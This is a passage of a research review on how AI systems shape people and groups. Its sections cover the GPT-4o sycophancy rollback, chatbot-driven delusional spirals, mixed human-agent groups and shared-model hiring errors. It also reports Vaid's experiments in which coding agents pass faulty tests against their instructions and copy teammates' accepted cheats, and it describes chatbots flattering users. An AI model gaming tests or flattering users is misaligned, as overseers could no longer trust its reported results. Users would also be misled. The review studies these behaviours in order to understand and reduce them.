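Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' response. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

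The episode shows that user ratings can contribute to a model that flatters everyone, but not how much of the flattery they caused. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also rated flattering replies more highly, which makes the role of ratings more plausible. The feedback loop would have compounded only if users had also rated the more flattering model highly and OpenAI had then trained on those ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update before that could happen. This damped the loop, but it required OpenAI to override a measure of user satisfaction that favored the update.

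### When agents learn from other agents

Agents now often work in teams, where one agent's output becomes part of another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether cheating can spread this way. The experiments involved six models and 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. The agents wrote code for programming problems, each of which came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

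Agents that worked alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that read it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

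Agents may copy such cheats because the label "accepted" works as permission, or simply because the cheat gives them a method that passes when no honest submission can. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the cheat identical and changed the information about it in the record. When the record also showed that auditors had overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The label therefore matters, but the example alone seems to have a large effect too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then found the cheat in their record still cheated.

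Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the record already listed it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12 per cent after three rounds.

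Nobody retrained any model during these experiments, so the habit could persist only in text the agents could still read. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents without that history. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. On the second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating could therefore spread quickly and still have little lasting effect. A permanent shared memory, or later training on the accepted code, might change that, but Vaid did not test either.

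The results also depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 96 per cent of the time when the record contained one accepted cheat. Another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, cheated 58 per cent of the time under the same condition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which the record contained an accepted cheat, so agents do not always pick up cheating from each other's work. All the tasks were programming problems. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the study does not show how often such chains start in ordinary use.

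### Do chatbots and people amplify each other's beliefs?

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users and chatbots can influence each other in a loop that harms the user's mental health. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. For example, a user might mention a suspicion that colleagues deliberately left them out of a lunch. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable because its training favoured agreeable answers. People tend to give extra weight to evidence that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), and a fluent, confident reply can seem like an independent opinion. The user's next message is firmer, and the chatbot's next reply builds on it. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people who are isolated or prone to psychosis, partly because they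 have fewer chances to check their beliefs with other people.

Dohnány and colleagues tested their proposal by simulating 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another copy played the chatbot. More paranoia in either side's message predicted more in the other's next message. This is evidence that a chatbot's replies can drift towards a paranoid user's view, but a simulation cannot show how real patients react. The mutual influence also does not prove that paranoia would keep escalating, because that depends on how strongly each side affects the other and how much each side carries over from its own previous turn. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

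A chatbot's agreement can strengthen a user's belief even when the user reasons correctly from their assumptions. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the lunch was a deliberate snub, or odds of 1 to 4. The user assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false, and treats each agreement as new evidence. Each agreement then doubles the odds, so after four they are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement was not evidence and the belief should have stayed at 20 per cent.

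*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead a user into a delusional spiral even if the user updates beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. Forcing the chatbot to be factual makes spirals less common in the model but does not end them, because true statements can still mislead if they all favour one side. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides experimental support for a milder version of this effect. People had to discover a hidden rule while interacting with a chatbot, and its default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer.

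*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines how people and chatbots influence each other, using 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of these users came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). A language model labelled 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades from turn to turn. A version in which the person and the chatbot influence each other fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person.

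The four influences differed in strength and duration. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but only about 22 per cent of that effect remained one turn later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first, but about 42 per cent of it remained after a turn. The chatbot's own earlier text had the most persistent influence, with about 76 per cent of its effect on the chatbot's later messages remaining from each turn to the next, and also the largest total influence over the conversations. If the estimate is right, opening a new chat could interrupt a spiral even when the user's belief has not changed, because it removes the text that the chatbot has been continuing.

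This is the closest anyone has come to observing the full loop, but it does not establish cause. If a user's illness is getting worse, the chatbot's replies may reflect this one message before it shows up in the labels for the user's own words. The replies would then predict the user's later delusions without causing them. Mehta and colleagues rule out a controlled experiment on delusions as unethical. The data also cannot show how common such spirals are, because most of the participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them.

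None of these studies follows the complete loop in the same people over months with a comparison group. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had comparison groups, but its chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so it could not test the part of the loop that depends on memory. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, November 2026) still calls for independent long-term studies. It describes a four-week trial with 981 people in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

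Over longer periods, bad experiences might weaken the loop by driving users away. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this in interviews, diaries and observations of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner had relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had made her more capable overall, and many others put up with errors for the same reason. However, the study recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up chatbots after a bad mistake.

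## How do effects spread through a group, including to people who never used an agent?

Someone who picks up a habit from an assistant brings it to their dealings with colleagues and relatives, who may never have used one. Agents can also affect such people more directly, by joining their groups or competing with them on roads and in markets. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) collects cases of harm to people around the user, including one in which an assistant broadcast a false claim about someone on an impersonator's instructions. Whether such effects grow depends largely on whether other people copy, ignore or work around what the agents do.

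### Agents as members of a group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* is the most detailed experiment on mixed groups. Each session had 24 players, some of them people and the rest agents running on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random, and both partners wrote one English sentence about the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the sentences were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores, so they had a reason to agree, but no description was inherently better than another. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

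The table shows the average similarity between all pairs of descriptions in the last round, where 1 means identical. The last column gives the share of those pairs that compare one agent's description with another's.

| Agents | People | Share of agents | Final similarity | Agent–agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.75 | 1% |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.53 | 10% |
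| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.59 | 24% |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.73 | 55% |

Three agents seemed to help the group agree, and eight or twelve made agreement harder. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but the group settled on a different kind of description. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a description compares the figure to something in the real world, the first group averaged 0.80 and the second 0.05. People in the second group were also less happy with their group's description.

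Part of the recovery at 75 per cent required no influence on people, because more than half of the pairs in that session compared two agents, and the agents' descriptions were already similar before the game began. But people did move towards the agents, and in every session with eight or more agents, they ended up significantly closer to the agents' opening descriptions than the agents did to the people's.

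### Why the agents pulled harder

Copies of one model started with similar descriptions, whereas people started with different ones. In the first 20 rounds, people also borrowed more from their partners than the agents did. Suppose, for illustration, that in each round people close 10 per cent of the gap between the two sides and agents close 2 per cent. People then cover five sixths of the distance, so the two sides meet near where the agents began. The group ends up closer to the starting point of the side that moves less, even if that side never argues for anything.

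The agents' words spread more easily than their ideas. When the group included eight agents, they accounted for 61 per cent of the early use of words that lasted to the end. This share is adjusted for group size, so 50 per cent would mean that an agent contributed as much as a person. For the ideas behind the words, such as seeing the figure as an animal or as a set of shapes, the agents' share was only about 36 per cent, but it was 100 per cent when there were 18 agents.

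Further sessions with eight agents tested this explanation by changing the agents' instructions or model. Instructing agents to stick to their own wording lowered final similarity by another 10 per cent, but more than doubled their influence on ideas relative to their influence on words. Instructing them to imitate their partners did not change similarity significantly, but reduced their relative influence on ideas by 43 per cent. In another session, the agents ran on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, and similarity rose to 0.73, slightly above the all-human group. The paper's explanation is that the smaller model's wording drifted from round to round, which gave people nothing fixed to converge on, so they converged on one another.

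These results come from very few groups, since the experiment's 127 human participants were exactly enough for one session in each of its eight conditions. The paper's significance tests treat players in the same session as independent observations, but those players influence one another, so the tests overstate how certain the differences are. A second all-human group might have ended well above or below 0.70 by chance. The dip and the recovery may be real, but it would be a mistake to apply the percentages to a workplace. Every session used the same figure and the same family of models, and only the score depended on the description, so a player had less reason to reject the word "triangle" than a team choosing a budget has to reject a bad proposal.

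### When it pays to be different

Drivers gain by choosing the road that others avoid, so people's reactions can reduce the agents' effect. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 20 players chose between two identical roads for 40 rounds. Each road took 20 minutes plus 4 minutes for every player on it, so everyone's trip took 60 minutes if they split evenly. Before each choice, a message named the road that had been less crowded in the last round and warned that many drivers might now switch to it. The agents, all copies of one GPT model, almost never took the named road, while people in the same rooms took it increasingly often.

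In rooms with 5 agents, people and agents both averaged 61 minutes. With 10 agents, people averaged 57 minutes and agents 67, and with 15 agents, people averaged 44 and agents 80. If 10 agents crowd onto one road, 10 people can still even out the traffic by taking the other, but if 15 agents do, the 5 remaining people can do no better than a 15 to 5 split, which means 80 minutes on the crowded road and 40 on the other.

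All-human rooms with the same message averaged 62 minutes, so having 15 agents in the room saved each person about 18 minutes. This spillover benefited people without an agent. The agents had no real clients, but anyone they had represented would have lost time. This transfer is not visible in the average for the whole room, which was 71 minutes. The comparison is rough because Ezaki and colleagues ran the all-human rooms separately.

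Non-users might also benefit from better offers. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips, and in some games each player could hand over a turn to an agent. Players who never let the agent make an offer in those games gained 21.6 per cent more than players in earlier all-human groups. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and players chose whether to delegate, so those who refused may have been better bargainers. When the same model only advised players, its offers were about as good, but players who ignored it showed no such gain, which makes it less likely that better offers alone explain the difference.

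### Learning from people who learned from a machine

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether a useful strategy can outlast the machine that found it. Their 1,155 participants played a game of 10 moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each move. A cautious player could gain 200 points on every move, for at most 2,000. A better route began with three losses of 50 points, followed by seven gains of 400, for a total of 2,650. Most people avoid the early losses, so they never discover the better route.

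The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the first-generation players were small neural networks that had learned the game by trial and error and had no language with which to explain themselves. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, picked one to learn from, watched replays of that player's moves and tried to repeat them. They then solved new networks in the game on their own, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. Players did not know whether a teacher was a person or a machine. No player saw the same game network twice, so copying a fixed list of moves would not have worked.

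In the 15 all-human populations, one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations that began with machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. People in nine of them still used the strategy in the last generation, three steps removed from anyone who had watched a machine. Between 30 and 50 per cent of players in each later generation could also describe the strategy in writing, although nobody passed these descriptions on.

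The advantage shrank as it passed down the generations. People who could learn directly from machines scored about 405 points more per network than their counterparts in all-human populations, while those in the last generation scored about 229 more. This decline is equivalent to each generation passing on 83 per cent of the advantage, though the average combines populations that kept the strategy with others that lost it, and the estimate for the last generation is uncertain. The machines never learned from the people, so the effect accumulated by persisting and spreading, without a feedback loop that could make it compound.

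This is the strongest evidence that a beneficial effect can reach people who had no contact with a machine. But Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task to make this possible. In pilot studies, people found easy strategies without help and failed to learn very complicated ones, so the researchers chose a difficulty in between. The game also has a correct answer and scores players accurately. Outside the laboratory, research that Brinkmann and colleagues cite has found that Go players have improved since the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. But Go also has a clear winner, while much of the advice people get from chatbots has no comparably clear measure of success.

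A machine may also influence people indirectly by changing whom they listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked 1,265 people to rate whether political statements were true. Some saw answers from three other participants, while others saw answers from two participants and an accurate, personalized message from a language-model bot. On a five-point scale, ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. People with a bot also went on to follow participants whose beliefs were more accurate.

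However, Proma and colleagues measured this second effect in a way that exaggerates it. They averaged the accuracy of the sources each person followed, but left out the most accurate one. For people who followed the bot, the omitted source was the bot, so all their human sources stayed in the average, while people without a bot had their best human source removed, which lowered their average. Some difference would therefore have appeared even if the bot had not changed anyone's choice of sources.

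### Where influence stopped

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether behavior spreads on Reddit, a discussion site where users can give each other awards. The researchers set up some accounts that looked human and others that announced themselves as bots. Both followed a script, so the experiment tested labels and gestures rather than AI agents. The accounts gave fairly inexperienced users an award worth a dollar for a recent post or comment, with a short message that praised its logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that it had won a lottery. The two types of account, the four messages and a control group that received nothing made nine conditions, with 2,442 observations in total.

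None of the awards led recipients to write more in the next 12 hours. Recipients of a lottery award from a bot wrote fewer and shorter contributions than the control group, in a less positive tone. Other users did not respond more to recipients' later contributions, except that recipients who got moral praise from a human-looking account received more votes on theirs.

Even these few effects may be due to chance. The study compared eight kinds of award with the control group on nine measures of activity, content and impact, for a total of 72 tests. If awards had no effect, three or four of those tests would produce p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and four did. Oda and colleagues report uncorrected results and say that the apparent benefit of moral praise disappears under stricter tests. They also warn that nine conditions may have left too few users in each to detect a weak effect.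 An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards encourage people to write, but it used anonymous awards, a sample three times as large with only two conditions, and an older version of the award system.

A hospital experiment with much higher stakes still found no spread. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, giving randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share with a test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent.

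If doctors had learned from these encounters, their other patients should have received different care too. Chen and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing some doctors whose patients would not get the chatbot. Patients without access received similar care whether or not their doctor was also seeing patients who had it, and the doctors' practice showed no lasting change after the trial. The researchers found a direct effect on patients with access but detected no spillover through doctors.

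However, only roughly one in twelve of a participating doctor's patients used the chatbot, because half were offered it and 17 per cent of those used it. The trial cannot rule out that doctors would change more if nearly all their patients arrived with the same advice. The effect on patients may have lasted. Three to six months later, visits by those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, although this result is only marginally significant.

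### Traces in everyday records

Experiments of this kind last weeks at most. Public records cover years, but they make it harder to tell what caused a change. *When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) followed 2,991 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code together, for two years before and after each adopted its first regular bot. These bots follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update whenever a component the project uses has a new version. They don't hold conversations, so they are very different from current coding agents.

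After projects adopted bots, the same people kept contributing more consistently. An index of this continuity, which excludes the bots, rose from 0.22 to 0.40. Chains of edits in which contributors overwrote one another's lines fell from 0.64 to 0.23 per active contributor per month. Projects with more bot activity had fewer such chains, but this association disappeared once the analysis accounted for how regularly people worked together and how much they specialised. Shi and Gong suggest that people organise their work around a predictable bot, and that the bot affects the team by changing how people work with one another.

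Other explanations also fit the data. Every project in the sample adopted a bot, so there is no comparison group. Conflict had been rising until the month of adoption, and a project that adopts a bot when conflict is at its peak may have recovered anyway. Maintainers might also have introduced new rules or recruited new people at the same time. Shi and Gong acknowledge all of this and claim only a close association in time.

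Continuity among contributors would also have risen without the bot if many projects were just becoming active when they adopted it, and the study's descriptive figures suggest this may have happened. The rate of overwriting can be calculated only for projects with at least one active contributor, and the researchers could calculate it for 2,383 projects before adoption and 2,868 afterwards. About 600 projects therefore seem to have had no active human contributor in the year before the bot arrived, compared with about 120 in the year after.

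Changes in how people speak may show effects spreading on a far larger scale. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with language models pass to others through conversation, but they do not test this. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined 1.4 million podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", and reports a measurable influence on unscripted speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a weaker increase in speech than in writing, where people may paste in a model's words without adopting them. It also cautions that models may be overusing words that were already becoming popular.

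To settle this question, researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record both their own use of AI and the AI-written language they encounter. Without records of each speaker's own use, researchers could not separate a direct effect on users from a spillover effect on everyone else, even if they proved that AI influences speech.

### What helps influence travel

Usefulness helps a behavior spread most when people can see that it works. In the network game, learners knew each teacher's score before choosing whom to copy. When learners in Brinkmann and colleagues' computer simulation of the game picked teachers at random instead, the machines no longer gave their populations a lasting advantage. An award on Reddit gave its recipient no method that others could copy. In the naming game, a description became useful only because many players used it. People can therefore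 pass on a convention they do not particularly like, as the six people among 18 agents seem to have done.

Repetition may explain some of the contrast between the studies. In the naming game, people played with agents or their imitators for up to 40 rounds, and learners in the network game studied four solutions by the same teacher, while a Reddit user received one award. None of these studies varied only the number of contacts, so this explanation is still a plausible guess.

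Knowing that a machine is involved may only partly limit its influence. After the naming game, people rated how willing they would be to adopt sentences their partners had written. Their ratings were about half a point lower on a five-point scale when they believed the partner was an AI. Similarly, Reddit users were more likely to send a private reply to an apparent human than to a bot. But people in the naming game also gave higher ratings to sentences that were close to what the whole group was saying. Once agents' wording has become common, a person may read it in another human's sentence, where distrust of machines would not lead them to reject it.

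The label "human" or "AI" matters less when people see only the result of everyone's behaviour. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one programmed agent repeatedly decided how much to pay into a common fund and then saw feedback on the group as a whole. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not. People on the two roads also adapted to agents they could not identify. When they were asked afterwards what share of the players had been AI, their average guesses were between 63 and 69 per cent, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

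The share of agents mattered in both games. In the naming game, eight agents among 24 players were enough to disrupt agreement, although eight agents running on a smaller model were not. In the road game, people could fully offset the agents' choices until agents made up more than half of the players. The relevant share is the one among the people and agents that a person deals with. A city where 10 per cent of patients consult a chatbot could contain a clinic where nearly all of them do, and the doctors there would be the first to show whether the hospital result still holds when use is that high.

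## What happens when many groups rely on the same few models?

Groups that never meet can still change together if they use the same language model. This can happen through learning. The model trains on what people in both groups believe, they read its answers and revise their beliefs, and those revised beliefs go into its next round of training. It can also happen without learning. If a hundred employers screen job applications with one model, they all make the same mistakes about the same people. This is shared-model correlation, a similarity between decisions that arises because they come from the same or similar models. The groups may have nothing in common except the model, whereas the people and agents in the naming game grew alike by talking to each other.

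### Learning from beliefs that the model helped to form

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to a standard model of how opinions spread. Everyone starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown number, and no more evidence arrives later. In each round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. The theory uses these quantities:

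- The trust matrix has one row per person or group, which shows how they divide their attention among everyone's beliefs, including their own.
- Training weights, α, are the shares that each group's beliefs have in the system's training data.
- Reliance, β, is the weight that people give to the system's answer instead of to one another.
- Updating speed depends on ρ, the share of its previous answer that the system keeps each round. A low ρ means fast updating.
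- The learning gap is the distance between the belief that everyone finally reaches and the plain average of all the original evidence, which is the ideal.

After the first round, beliefs and answers follow two rules:

next answer = ρ × current answer + (1 − ρ) × average of current beliefs, using the training weights

next belief = (1 − β) × average of trusted beliefs + β × current answer

Suppose two equally large groups of tenants want to know what share of damp complaints the ombudsman upholds. The first group has seen only successes, so its signal is 1. The second has seen only failures, so its signal is 0. The ideal answer is 0.5. The first group's trust row is (0.9, 0.1), meaning it gives 90 per cent of its attention to its own members and 10 per cent to the second group. The second group's row is (0.3, 0.7). Without AI, the two beliefs move to 0.9 and 0.3, then to 0.84 and 0.48, and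 both settle at 0.75. The first group's evidence counts three times as much as the second's because the second group listens to the first three times as much as the first listens to it.

We now add an AI system with equal training weights, a reliance of 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. Its first answer is 0.5, which is exactly right. But the groups still trust each other unequally, and from the next round on, the beliefs in the training data reflect that imbalance. Everyone ends up at about 0.64, so the learning gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.14.

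If the first group writes most of what appears online, its training weight might be 0.9 and the other group's 0.1. Everyone then settles at about 0.82, further from the truth than without AI, although nobody's evidence or trust has changed. If the first group's weight were 0.75, matching the influence it already had, the result would stay at 0.75. The system can therefore correct an imbalance or make it worse by changing how much each group's evidence counts.

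### Does it help to update slowly?

The example shows reweighting, but it doesn't establish the paper's main result, which is about speed. If we change only ρ in the example, the final belief changes as follows.

| Training weight on the first group | Fast (ρ = 0.1) | Medium (ρ = 0.5) | Slow (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

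Slow updating brings the result closer to 0.5 when the training weights match the sizes of the groups, but makes it worse when the weights are far off. A slow system stays near its first answer and people drift towards that answer, so the result depends mostly on the training weights. With a fast system, the result depends more on who trusts whom. Speed matters because a developer can choose the training weights but usually doesn't know who trusts whom.

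The theorem by Acemoglu and colleagues concerns a majority and a minority whose members mostly talk to their own side. If the majority is twice as large and people are ten times as likely to have a link within their group as across groups, the majority gives less than 5 per cent of its attention to the minority, while the minority gives 17 per cent of its attention to the majority. The majority then has 78 per cent of the influence, although it makes up only two thirds of the population. The theorem is about training weights that would reduce the learning gap for every degree of segregation within a wide range and for every level of reliance in either group. A range of such weights, however narrow, exists if and only if ρ is above some threshold.

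Giving the minority extra weight in training can also fail as a correction. If both groups rely on the system equally and only a little, and the minority has more than half the training weight, the system helps only when segregation is moderate. The extra weight overcorrects when the groups mix freely, and when they hardly talk to each other, the majority has too little influence to counter what the system has learned from the minority.

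The argument for slow updating assumes that all the evidence arrives at the start, and that the system forms its first answer from this evidence before anyone has influenced anyone else. A slow system therefore keeps evidence that this influence hasn't affected. If the ombudsman changed its policy next year, the same system would keep giving people the old success rate, and the theory doesn't account for that drawback. Slow retraining might not be enough anyway, because an agent that searches the web can use what people wrote this morning.

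People in the theory are also more passive than real people. They never ask whether the system is repeating their own opinion back to them, and they rely on it just as much after it has been wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest extending the theory to allow changing reliance and several competing systems. As it stands, the theory shows how a feedback loop through training could distort what a society believes, but not whether any existing model updates too fast.

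### One global system or several local ones?

In the same paper, Acemoglu and colleagues argue for systems that each learn from one community about one topic. Suppose tenants in social housing have first-hand evidence about repairs, while private tenants have it about deposits. A local system for repairs trains only on what the social tenants believe about repairs, and they rely on it more than the private tenants do. A second system does the same for deposits, with the groups reversed. They prove that the two local systems reduce the learning gap on both topics, however fast they update. If one global system replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic, because it uses the same training weights for both, and weights that favour social tenants suit repairs but not deposits.

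Much of this conclusion follows from the proof's assumptions. Somebody has to know which group is well informed about each topic, and each local system receives only that group's beliefs. The global system cannot vary its weights by topic, so the theorem would not apply to a large model that learned to give more weight to social tenants on repairs and to private tenants on deposits. The uninformed start with a belief of 0 when the true answer is 1, rather than with no opinion, so any system that uses their beliefs trains on errors. The proof is a good reason to keep specialised sources separate where expertise is local and easy to identify. It is a weaker reason to expect a small repairs model to beat a large general one, because it leaves out any advantage the larger model might gain from more data.

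### Rejected once, rejected everywhere

Feedback through training takes time, but institutions' errors become correlated as soon as they use the same system. Suppose every employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 20 per cent of suitable applicants, and each applicant tries five employers. If the tools make their mistakes independently, about 3 in 10,000 suitable applicants are rejected by all five. If the employers share one tool that gives each applicant the same verdict everywhere, 2,000 in 10,000 are. Suitable applicants average one wrongful rejection in both cases, and an audit of any one employer would find the same error rate, but with the shared tool all the errors fall on the same people.

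Researchers call such reliance on one algorithm an algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, mention the known concern that a shared algorithm can shut the same applicant out of many jobs, but their theorem is about employers. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Under certain conditions, both firms rationally choose the algorithm, even though their combined hires would have been better if neither had used it.

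An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One applicant is strong and two are weak. A human evaluator ranks the strong applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 65 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 15 per cent. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the strong applicant whenever it ranks that applicant first or second, which is 85 per cent of the time.

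If both firms use human evaluators, the first to choose hires the strong applicant 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's independent list ranks the strong applicant above the remaining weak one 70 per cent of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the strong applicant is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 per cent. Yet neither firm would give up the algorithm alone, because the algorithm improves a firm's own chance of hiring the strong applicant, averaged over going first and second, whatever its rival uses. If the rival uses the algorithm, that chance is 42.5 per cent with the algorithm and 42.25 per cent with a human evaluator. If the rival uses a human evaluator, the figures are 47.5 and 44 per cent.

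The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that such losses have a limit. (The earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) When each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total quality of the people hired is always at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. The proof covers any number of firms and sources, but it requires that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee therefore weakens when a shared model is biased and systematically ranks some good candidates below worse ones, and in extreme cases it disappears. It also doesn't protect individual applicants, since the same few people can be rejected every time even when total quality is high.

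### Evidence from real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, whose software is much simpler than a language model. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a classifier compares their play with that of people already in the job. Different positions usually have different classifiers, but pymetrics keeps game results for 330 days, so one session can count toward applications to several employers.

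Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation from any classifier, and of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, the average rate, these shares would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. This comparison is rough because positions have different rejection rates. But Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and also found more people with no recommendation than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

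They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and the share of applicants whom every firm ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess in their own data may come from centralised screening. However, the earlier researchers designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, so competent employers would turn down some of the same people even if they shared no software. The data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor.

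The vendor's classifiers always produce the same decision from the same game results, so the researchers could also calculate how applicants would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 classifiers, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply to only a few jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to positions with overlapping pools of applicants, each person had to apply to 25 positions before the share with no recommendations fell below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the classifiers' decisions had been independent.

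### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid a monoculture by buying from different companies, but this works only if the models really differ. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems with shared components would treat the same person alike, even if the systems were not identical. Language models share a great deal, including training text from the same public web pages.

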